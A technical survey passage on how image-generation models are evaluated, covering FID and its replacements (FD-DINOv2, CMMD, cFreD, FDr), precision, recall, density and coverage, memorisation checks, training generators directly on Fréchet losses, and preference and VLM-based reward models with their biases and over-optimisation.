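A generator can fool people who judge one image at a time and still get a poor FID. Stein and colleagues found that a lack of variety doesn't explain this mismatch, even though people can't notice repetition when they judge single images. They measured variety with the Vendi score, computed separately for each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, for instance, had a better FID than most diffusion models, although its variety was further from that of the training photographs. They also found that people don't mistake unusual real photographs for fakes.

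Replacing Inception removed most of the disagreement. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a network trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, and call the resulting Fréchet distance FD-DINOv2. ConvNeXt, a bigger classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes, did not help and still concentrated on the same narrow parts of each image. The choice of distance mattered little, since for any given network the Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to unlimited images and the kernel distance behind KID ranked the generators almost identically.

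FD-DINOv2 is therefore a good first replacement for FID when the images have class labels or no labels and the main question is realism. It puts less weight on variety. Stein and colleagues compared strongly and weakly guided versions of the diffusion model DiT. The strongly guided version made visibly similar pictures within each class. Its FD-DINOv2 was worse than the weakly guided version's, but still very good compared with other models.

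### What two moments leave out

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows how much FID can miss by keeping only means and covariances. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception mean and covariance matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for other real ImageNet photographs. KID was also lower for the noise.

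The comparison makes the noise look better than it should, for two reasons. With only 512 images, most of the 58.6 is the small-sample excess described earlier, and Chen fitted the noise to the same photographs that served as the reference. A second experiment avoids both problems. Chen constructed a distribution of features that has two separate clusters but the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, and drew fresh samples from it. With 2,000 samples on each side, its FID against real features was 24.5, compared with 24.3 between two sets of real features. With 25,000, the two figures were 2.00 and 1.99. More samples don't reveal the clusters because FID compares only means and covariances.

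Among ordinary generators, this fault seems to matter less than the choice of network. KID responds to third moments, which FID ignores, yet Stein and colleagues found that the two distances ranked generators almost identically. The missing moments become important when someone optimises the statistics directly.

CMMD, a metric from 2024, replaces both the network and the kernel used in KID. It uses CLIP features and a Gaussian kernel,

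$$k(x, y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

and then combines average similarities within and between the two sets as KID does. With this kernel the true distance is zero only if the two distributions of features are identical. The earlier feature that is always −1 or +1, which neither FID nor KID can tell from a standard Gaussian, shows the difference. With $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.568 within the two-valued set, 0.577 within the Gaussian set and 0.551 between them. The distance is 0.568 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.551, or about 0.04.

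The evaluator must choose $\sigma$, the scale at which two images count as similar, and a poor choice can hide a fault. One of Chen's tests replaced a growing share of a set of real features with slightly altered copies of other real features, then restored the mean and covariance. A kernel as wide as the typical distance between images did not respond, and neither did FID or KID. A kernel about a sixth as wide tracked the share of copies, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.98.

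Chen's method, ZID, combines six statistics of how similar images are within each set. It also estimates whether the generated images vary too little or too much, which an unsigned distance cannot show. Chen generated images of six ImageNet classes with DiT at guidance strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. FID, KID and the ZID score were all lowest at 2, while ZID's estimate of variation showed too much at 1 and too little at 4 and 8. To test whether two sets differ at all, ZID shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recomputes the score each time. This test found a difference for every CIFAR-10 generator Chen tried, even with 200 real and 200 generated images, so its pass-or-fail result is little help in ranking models.

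### Distances that take the prompt into account

None of these metrics checks whether an image matches its prompt. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, propose a distance that does, called cFreD. It averages over prompts the Fréchet distance between real and generated images for the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{cFreD} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|\mu_{y|x} - \mu_{\hat y|x}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{y|x} + \Sigma_{\hat y|x} - 2(\Sigma_{y|x}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{\hat y|x}\,\Sigma_{y|x}^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)\Big],$$

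where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a real image and $\hat y$ a generated one. Few datasets have enough real images for each prompt to estimate these quantities directly. Koo and colleagues treat text and image features as jointly Gaussian, which lets them work out the conditional means and covariances from how text and image features vary together across the whole dataset. They used DINOv2 for the images and a CLIP-type network for the text.

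Suppose a dataset has two prompts, "a dog" and "a cat", and a single image feature that is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A generator that swaps the animals still makes equal numbers of each, so its FID is zero. But its mean for each prompt is off by 2, so its cFreD is 2² = 4. A generator that draws either animal at random, regardless of the prompt, also has an FID of zero. Its mean for each prompt is 0 instead of ±1, and its standard deviation is 1 instead of 0, so its cFreD is 1 + 1 = 2.

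Koo and colleagues compared metrics with human voters using rank accuracy, the share of model pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the voters do. Guessing would give 50%. The HPDv2 column covers nine older generators and a set of real photographs. The COCO column covers nine newer generators, with pictures for 1,000 prompts.

| Metric | HPDv2 | COCO prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 86.7% | 41.7% |
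| FD-DINOv2 | 86.7% | 36.1% |
| CMMD | 80.0% | 30.6% |
| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt) | 15.6% | 47.2% |
| cFreD | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| HPSv2 (a reward model) | 88.9% | 80.6% |

The high figures for HPDv2 partly reflect how its reference set was chosen. People did not always like the real photographs best, so the reference set used the most popular image for each prompt. A generator that often won the vote therefore supplied much of the reference set, which helped give it a low distance. On COCO, where the references were real photographs, FID, FD-DINOv2 and CMMD all did worse than chance. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the best FID of the nine generators, 10.14, but came seventh with voters. Its successor, SDXL, had a slightly worse FID of 10.31 but came sixth, with a clearly higher rating. FLUX.1, the voters' favourite, was fifth on FID.

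That test has weaknesses too. A thousand images are too few for a reliable FID, and all nine scores lay between 10.14 and 11.68. The human ratings came from a public leaderboard, whose voters judged different images. Even so, FD-DINOv2's result shows that agreement with people about realism on ImageNet does not carry over to preferences among modern text-to-image models, where voters also care about style and whether the image follows the prompt.

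cFreD put 24 of the 36 pairs in the right order, which is better than the other distances but well short of the reward models. It also had an advantage in its design. The team tried all combinations of 43 image networks and 43 text networks, and ran its analysis of these choices on a third set of human votes, the PartiPrompts Arena. Its correlation with voters there was 0.73, barely above the 0.70 of FID and FD-DINOv2. A weighted sum of FID and CLIPScore was no substitute. With weights fitted on the COCO test it reached 60% there, then fell to 30% on HPDv2.

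cFreD suits text-to-image models for which the evaluator has real images paired with prompts. Because it needs no human votes, it can also serve in fields such as medical or aerial imaging, where reward models have little to go on. With one image per prompt, it cannot show whether a generator repeats itself when it gets the same prompt again.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

To score realism and variety separately, precision and recall use nearest neighbours in feature space to decide which regions each set occupies.

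1. For every real image, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and draw a sphere of that radius around the image.
2. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres.
3. For recall, swap the two sets: draw the spheres around the generated images and count the share of real images that fall inside at least one.

An isolated image has distant neighbours, so its sphere is very large. Suppose five real images have feature values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and $k$ is 2. The sphere around 10 runs from 2 to 18, because its second-nearest neighbour is 8 away. A generator that produces 6, 8, 13 and 14 has a precision of 1, since all four values lie in that sphere. Its recall is also 1, because the generated images are far apart and their spheres cover every real value. Yet the generator makes nothing like the four real images between 0 and 3.

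Density and coverage, which appeared in 2020, draw spheres only around the real images. Let $B_i$ be the sphere around real image $i$, and let there be $N$ real and $M$ generated images. Then

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \#\{i : \hat y_j \in B_i\}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : B_i \text{ contains a generated image}\}.$$

Density counts how many spheres each generated image falls into, so one oversized sphere contributes little. In the example, each generated image lies in one sphere and $k$ is 2, so density is 0.5. Only one of the five spheres around real images contains a generated image, so coverage is 0.2.

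Chen measured how reliably these metrics detect particular faults in sets of 200 images. In each experiment, Chen altered a set of real CIFAR-10 features in a known way and tested whether the metric distinguished it from an unaltered set. The table gives the share of 300 trials in which the metric did so. A metric that detects nothing would score about 0.05.

| Alteration | FID | KID | Recall | Density | Coverage | ZID |
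|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features 5% closer to their mean | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Random noise added to the features | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| All features shifted in one direction | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Two of the ten classes missing | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FID and KID were the best of the established metrics at detecting missing classes but detected almost nothing when every class shrank slightly, while recall did the opposite. Coverage was the only neighbour-based score that reliably detected the missing classes. When Chen removed half of the 200 classes from another dataset, coverage fell to 0.33 while FID stayed at 0.94. These samples are small, and every method would do better with more images.

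Density detected the slight shrinkage almost every time, but it wrongly scored the shrunken set as better. It rose because images close to the centre lie inside more spheres. Chen found the same pattern when truncating a face generator, which makes its faces more alike. As truncation tightened, density rose from 0.96 to 1.94 and precision from 0.82 to 0.96, while recall fell from 0.75 to 0.22. In the DiT experiment, the strongest guidance gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.025. An evaluator who reports precision or density without recall or coverage may therefore present a loss of variety as an improvement.

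Stein and colleagues also found that high precision did not consistently go with a high human error rate, whichever network supplied the features, and they prefer the Fréchet distance for ranking models. Precision and recall are most useful for explaining why a distance changed. Density and coverage are better when the real set contains outliers, and coverage is especially useful for checking whether the generator has dropped whole kinds of image.

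### Copies of training images

FID, precision, recall and the other distances reward copies of training images, because a copied photograph has realistic features and adds to the variety of the set.

Stein and colleagues tested three memorisation metrics on CIFAR-10, where most of the generators reproduced some training images almost pixel for pixel. None of the metrics reliably tracked the number of copies. Two of them gave nearly the same scores when the team replaced the training images with test images, which the generators were not trained on and could not have copied. The metrics were responding mainly to realism or lost variety.

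Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly, by computing the pixel distance from each generated image to its nearest training image and adjusting for how close the generated image is to other training images. The method needs tuning and manual checks. With it, they found no convincing pixel-level copies on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. Under 0.5% of the images from one large ImageNet model did closely reproduce the content of a training photograph, without matching its exact pixels. Copying therefore does not explain the lead that the top generators had on FD-DINOv2 for these larger datasets.

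### Training a generator to lower FID

For years researchers used FID only to evaluate generators. Its formula is differentiable, so in principle a generator could train on it, but a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images and a training step can usually process about a thousand. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) solved this with FD-loss, which estimates the statistics from a large population and passes gradients only through the current batch.

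In their preferred version, the trainer keeps a running average of the features' mean $\mu$ and of their second moment $M$ (the average of each feature vector multiplied by its own transpose). At each step the generator makes a batch of 1,024 images, and the trainer updates

$$\mu \leftarrow \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M \leftarrow \beta M + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma = M - \mu\mu^{\mathsf T},$$

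with $\beta = 0.999$. It then computes the Fréchet distance between these statistics and the real ones and treats everything from earlier batches as constant. The real statistics come from a single pass over the training set, after which the generator needs no real images.

With one feature, the gradient shows what the images learn from the population. If $f_i$ is the feature of image $i$ among $N$, then

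$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial f_i} = \frac{2}{N}\Big[(\mu - \mu_w) + (\sigma - \sigma_w)\,\frac{f_i - \mu}{\sigma}\Big].$$

The first term is the same for every image and moves them all towards the real mean. The second depends on where the image lies. When the generated set varies too little ($\sigma < \sigma_w$), it moves images away from their common centre, and a per-sample reward has no term that does this.

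The size of the population made a large difference. Yang and colleagues tested FD-loss on pMF-B, a small generator that makes each image in a single run of the network and starts with an FID of 3.31. Training on statistics from the current batch alone raised its FID to 3.84. Using a queue of features from the last 50,000 images lowered it to 0.89, and using the running average lowered it to 0.81. FD-loss could also turn a multi-step generator into a one-step one. JiT-L normally runs its network 200 times per image and has an FID of 2.59. When limited to one run, it produced unusable images with an FID of 292, but training with FD-loss lowered its one-run FID to 0.77.

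The largest version of the one-step generator, pMF-H, reached an FID of 0.72. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the training set, so by FID the generated images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of three-by-three grids of images from the same class and collected 2,929 votes. Voters preferred the FD-loss versions to the original generators, but they preferred real photographs to every generator, including the best version of pMF-H.

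To measure the remaining gap, Yang and colleagues compute Fréchet distances with several networks. The raw values are on very different scales, so they divide each by the distance of the real validation images $V$ from the training images $T$:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi}(G) = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G, T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V, T)}, \qquad \mathrm{FDr}^k(G) = \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}(G).$$

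Here $G$ is the generated set and $\phi$ is a feature network. Real validation images score 1, and a score of 2 means the generated set's distance is twice theirs. FDr⁶ averages the score over Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP (another network trained on images and text) and MAE (which learned to fill in hidden parts of images).

| Images | FID | FDr⁶ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
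| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| pMF-H before FD-loss | 2.29 | 6.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| pMF-H, FD-loss on Inception | 0.72 | 4.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| pMF-H, FD-loss on Inception, SigLIP and MAE | 0.77 | 1.89 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Training on Inception alone improved FDr⁶ here, but it worsened FDr⁶ for all three sizes of the JiT generator. On JiT-B, FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76 while FDr⁶ rose from 15.65 to 22.48. Training the small pMF-B on SigLIP features alone had the opposite effect, raising its FID from 3.31 to 7.71 and cutting its FDr⁶ from 13.70 to 5.85. The resulting images showed better-formed objects than those of the version with the lowest FID.

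FDr⁶ still uses the two-moment formula, and its average can hide uneven results. For the best pMF-H in the table, the six ratios are 0.46 for Inception, 0.57 for ConvNeXt, 0.35 for MAE, 1.74 for DINOv2, 2.46 for SigLIP and 5.77 for CLIP. Three are below the real images' score of 1, while CLIP's is almost six times that score. Evaluators who use FDr⁶ should also report the separate ratios and say which networks were used in training.

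Yang and colleagues also trained a generator to push the old scores as far as possible, using a learning rate 100 times higher than usual and the Inception Score as an additional target. It reached an Inception Score of 660, nearly three times that of real images, and an FID of 2.09. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and its FDr⁶ was 50.66.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (*AdvFD*, 2026) call this kind of failure Fréchet hacking. In their simplest demonstration, they left pMF-B unchanged and learned one noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise is plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also tracked JiT-B as it trained on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4%, while the ratio for CLIP, which was not used in training, rose by 8.5%.

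Gao and colleagues blame the fixed features. If the feature network doesn't respond to a flaw, the generator can keep that flaw throughout training. AdvFD adds a second feature network that keeps learning. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance on both the fixed and the changing features, and updating the second network to increase the distance on its own features, which exposes the remaining differences. The second network could increase the distance just by making all its features larger, because multiplying them by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. They prevent this by rescaling the features at each step so that the real images always have mean 0 and a covariance close to the identity matrix. Without the rescaling, JiT-B ended with an FID of 10.69.

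With it, the gains extended to networks that had no part in training. FDr³ is the average ratio over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Generator and training | FID | FDr⁶ | FDr³ (networks not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B, FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B, AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| JiT-H, FD-loss | 0.75 | 2.65 | 4.44 |
| JiT-H, AdvFD | 0.72 | 1.80 | 2.93 |
| pMF-H, FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
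| pMF-H, AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

Gao and colleagues checked that AdvFD's better scores did not come from its extra computation. When they trained JiT-B with FD-loss for as much time as AdvFD used, its FID rose to 1.71 and its FDr⁶ to 7.70. Freezing the additional network also made all three scores worse than with plain FD-loss. Even the best generator in the table is still 2.5 times as far from the training images as real photographs are, measured on features it did not train on.

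### What a low FID does and does not establish

A high FID is good evidence that something has gone wrong. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also consider FID dependable for tracking a single training run and for comparing settings of the same generator, where a lower score usually means better pictures. In these uses the architecture and training data stay the same, so any tendency to match the details Inception responds to most is likely to affect all the scores being compared.

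When generators differ in design, a lower FID shows only that the generated images' Inception features have a mean and covariance closer to those of real images. Claiming that the images are more realistic requires the same result from human judges or on features from a network that was not trained on ImageNet labels, such as DINOv2. FID is not independent evidence if an ImageNet classifier was used in training the generator, sampling from it or selecting its images. Likewise, a metric based on another network's features is not independent evidence if the generator was trained to match those features.

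FID scores on ImageNet also have little room left to improve. In the measurements on seven generators described earlier, the small-sample excess at 50,000 images averaged 0.63. If the excess is similar for pMF-H, only about 0.1 of its FID of 0.72 reflects a true difference in Inception's statistics. The versions that scored 0.72 and 0.77 are practically tied on FID, but their FDr⁶ scores are 4.86 and 1.89, respectively.

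For a text-to-image model, FID alone also does not show whether a given image is good, whether images follow their prompts or copy training images, or how much images vary for the same prompt.

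## Scoring single images with reward models

Unlike population metrics, per-sample rewards can show which of two images for the same prompt is better. They range from one-line formulas to networks trained on millions of human votes.

### Rewards that use no preference data

The simplest rewards are formulas. Brightness is the average pixel value, and JPEG compressibility is the size of the compressed file. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used file size as a measure of visual detail. File size rose from 313 to 335 after they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on their own reward. Formulas are useful for testing an optimisation method because the highest-scoring image is easy to work out. It is all white for brightness and close to random noise for file size, though neither is a good picture.

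A classifier can supply the reward for a generator that takes class labels. Ma and colleagues used the probability that Inception assigns to the requested class, so an image generated for "goldfish" scores well if Inception gives that class a high probability. Like the Inception Score, this reward measures the classifier's confidence, but it doesn't measure variety across images.

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP consists of an image network $f$ and a text network $g$, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar features. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, multiplied by a constant $w$:

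$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x, c) = w \cdot \max\!\left(\frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(c)\|},\; 0\right).$$

Papers compute CLIPScore with different constants and different versions of CLIP, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable. The generator FLUX.1-dev, for example, scores 0.71 in Ma and colleagues' tests and 30.7 in those of Koo and colleagues.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image features, trained to predict people's ratings of the visual quality of pictures. It scores an image without using the prompt, so a beautiful picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a lighthouse.

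### Preference models

ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series are trained on human preferences. Annotators see two or more images for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the model learns to score that image higher than the others.

| Model | Network it started from | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP | 98,000 images |
| ImageReward | BLIP, a relative of CLIP | about 137,000 comparisons |
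| PickScore | a larger CLIP | about 500,000 images |
| HPSv2 | the same size of CLIP | rankings of images from four generators |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model | over a million pairs |
| Arena reward model | Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model | about 5 million votes |

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from Arena, a public website where users compare images from two generators without knowing which image came from which.

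The usual training objective comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the probability that people prefer image $x_w$ to image $x_l$ for prompt $c$ as

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

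and the loss for one pair is $-\ln P$.

Suppose the model scores a photograph of a lighthouse 1.2 and a painting of it 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted chance of $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ that a voter picks the photograph. If the voter does, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$, and training widens the gap. If the voter picks the painting, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$, and training narrows the gap more strongly than it would have widened it. Over many votes, the total loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals the share of voters who chose the photograph, so a more lopsided vote leads to a larger gap. If three voters in four choose the photograph, the best gap is $\ln 3 = 1.10$, which gives a predicted chance of 75%.

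The loss depends only on that gap. Adding 5 to both lighthouse scores leaves the loss unchanged, and the model could add a different amount for every prompt without penalty. A PickScore of 22 therefore means little on its own, and average rewards are comparable only when both generators used the same prompts. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that most of these models learn from pairs but score images one at a time, and that a generator can raise such a score through superficial features such as brightness, contrast and saturation.

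### Vision-language models as graders

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. An evaluator can turn its answers into a reward in several ways:

- **The probability of "yes".** Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B "Is this a good image of: [prompt]?" and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score.
- **Numerical ratings.** Ma and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate each image from 0 to 100 on accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, and averaged the five.
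- **Checklists.** Ban and colleagues used a language model to break each prompt into yes/no questions, about 18 on average. For a mandala with tiny skulls, one question is whether there are skulls and another is whether they are tiny. If there are no skulls, the second automatically counts as "no". The reward is the share of questions that a VLM answers with "yes".
- **Comparisons.** The VLM sees two images and picks the better one. Ban and colleagues repeat each comparison with the order swapped, because the order can affect the answer, and count a split result as half a win.

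VLMs seem to be better at comparing images than at rating them. In *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024) found that VLMs were more accurate at choosing one image out of two than eight out of 16, so they used a series of two-way comparisons to select the best eight. Chen et al., in *MJ-Bench*, found that VLM judges gave more accurate and stable feedback in words than in numbers.

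Coarse scores also produce ties, which don't help a search choose among many good candidates. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the VLM-based reward UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 of 202 test pairs.

### How often rewards agree with people

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of images that people have voted on, counting how often it scores the winner higher. Random guessing gives 50%. *RubricRM* (2026) compares current models on MMRB2, which has 1,000 pairs, and GenAI-Bench, which has about 1,700. The last column covers the GenAI-Bench pairs on which three experts all agreed with the original label.

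| Model | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, expert-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |
| RubricRM-9B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | 69.2% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| PickScore | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| HPSv2 | 55.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |

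RubricRM is a VLM that writes weighted criteria for each prompt, then scores the two images on each criterion. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro are close to the top on every test. HPSv2 and PickScore, which papers still report most often, are barely better than guessing on MMRB2. But they beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GenAI-Bench, probably because it dates from 2024 and its images look more like the ones HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on. Every model scores about 10 points higher, or slightly less, on the verified pairs, so some of the apparent errors come from wrong labels or from pairs on which people disagree.

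Preference models also do best on data similar to their training data. On pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, Ba and colleagues measured accuracies of 74.8% for PickScore, 67.0% for HPSv2 and 64.6% for ImageReward. On ImageReward's data, Su and colleagues measured 61.6% for PickScore, 65.7% for HPSv2 and 65.1% for ImageReward. To find out how reliable a reward model is, an evaluator should test it on human votes about images from current generators.

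Reward models are better at ranking whole generators, as HPSv2 did in the COCO test, than at ranking single images. Averaging over a thousand prompts cancels a reward model's random errors on individual images, but not a consistent bias toward one kind of picture, which optimisation can exploit.

### Known biases

Ba and colleagues found that CLIP-based rewards tend to give low scores to detailed images made for simple prompts. They had a language model expand simple prompts, then compared the scores of images generated from the expanded and original versions. With the expanded prompts, the average CLIPScore fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914, while HPSv2 and PickScore fell very slightly. The aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

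To explain this, they approximate CLIP's score for an image $v$ and a text $t$ as

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v, t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}},$$

where $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are the amounts of information in the text and the image and $I(v;t)$ is the amount they share. Take a prompt with 4 units of information. A plain image with 4 units, 3 of them shared with the prompt, scores 3/√16 = 0.75. A richer image with 9 units, 3.5 of them shared, scores 3.5/√36 = 0.58, although it shows more of what the user asked for. The formula is only a rough model of what CLIP computes, but it gives the right direction.

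Ba and colleagues' remedy combines a reward that stops rising once the image contains everything in the prompt with one that depends only on the image. The combined reward ranked images from expanded prompts above images from the original prompts every time. But Ba and colleagues had assumed that the images from expanded prompts were better, without asking anyone to vote on them, so the perfect score shows only that the reward agrees with their assumption. Their human study is better evidence. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, and the generator trained on the image-only reward beat the original generator 70.9% of the time.

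However, users don't always want extra detail. Ban and colleagues had a language model sort 10,000 user prompts by how much freedom they leave the generator. About 31% were strict, such as a request for a sprite "with no background", and 24% were open, such as "cat in red moccasins". Penalising unrequested additions on every prompt produced a generator that beat its base model 60.5% of the time, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Penalising them only on strict prompts raised the win rate to 64.2%. A reward that treats extra detail the same way on every prompt is therefore wrong for some of them.

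Su and colleagues tested whether reward models score an image higher with a correct description than with an incorrect one. They used the same image for both descriptions so that differences in beauty could not affect the result. The incorrect descriptions swap the roles of the objects in Winoground, change their positions in WhatsUp, and change their number in the CVBench test. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

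| Model | Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | Roles | Positions | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The older models were much better at noticing that a description mentions an object missing from the picture, with accuracies from 82% to 96%. But they did no better than chance at noticing when two objects had swapped places, such as a cup to the right of a plate when the prompt asks for it on the left. HPSv3, which was built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored about 10 points higher than that model on human preferences but 8 to 17 points lower on these three tests. Su and colleagues suggest that the two images in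 a preference pair often differ in style as well as correctness, so a model can predict many votes from style alone.

Adding pairs with one image and two descriptions, which made up about a quarter of the training data, produced a reward model that matched people's choices on ImageRewardDB 66.3% of the time and kept much more of its visual understanding. When this model picked the best of 50 candidates per prompt, the generator FLUX.1-schnell scored 78.1% on GenEval, a test of objects, colours, positions and counts, compared with 75.7% using the next-best reward model.

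Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had visible defects, such as a bent tennis racket or a duplicated limb, and the other had none. Counting ties as half, ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs. HPS did so in 53% and the aesthetic predictor in 42%, which is worse than guessing.

### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model approximates human judgement, so optimising its score helps only while the score matches that judgement. Past some point the score keeps rising while the images stop improving or get worse, which is called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

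Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a strong open generator with 32 billion parameters, on one preference reward at a time, either PickScore or their own Arena model. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the results with the base model's images on 1,000 prompts. The reward kept rising during training, but the win rate peaked at 50.7% for the Arena reward and 46.1% for PickScore, so even the best stage of training brought no real improvement. On faithfulness to the prompt alone, both versions' win rates fell below 50% and kept falling. The five million votes behind the Arena reward were not enough to prevent this. When a single score covers both beauty and faithfulness, a gain in beauty can make up for a missing object, and beauty is easier to improve.

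When GPT-5.4 compared the same images, the Arena version won 41.7% of the time and the PickScore version 51.7%, reversing their order. A close result from a single VLM judge is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

Other rewards cause different problems. When Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS, its images became vivid and over-saturated and matched their prompts less well. Using an object detector as the reward led to simple scenes with the object in the middle and lower aesthetic scores. When Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on CLIP similarity, its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13.

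Combining rewards with different weaknesses helps. When Ban and colleagues added the checklist and the penalty for unrequested additions to the preference reward, FLUX.2-dev's win rate against its base model rose to 64.2%. They found two recurring faults in this version's images, unrequested garbled text and a photographic style where the prompt asked for another, and built a detector for each. A detected fault cancelled any positive preference reward for the image, while avoiding the fault added no reward. This worked better than giving clean images a bonus (63.5% versus 52.6%), but not better than training without detectors. Averaging the weights of the versions trained with and without detectors raised the win rate to 66.0%, and the averaged model scored 69 points higher than the base model on Arena's public leaderboard.

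### Scoring with held-out rewards

The standard check for over-optimisation is to score the images with held-out rewards, which the method did not optimise. If only the optimised reward rises, the method has probably exploited that reward's quirks.

Ma and colleagues applied this check to gradient-free search. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate images for DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. The search used 2,880 function evaluations per prompt, enough for 96 candidate images at 30 evaluations each. For each prompt, they kept the image that the verifier scored highest. The ensemble verifier ranks the candidates by each of the three rewards and averages the ranks. The last column is the average rating from Gemini, which was not used in any search.

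| Verifier | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble of the three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

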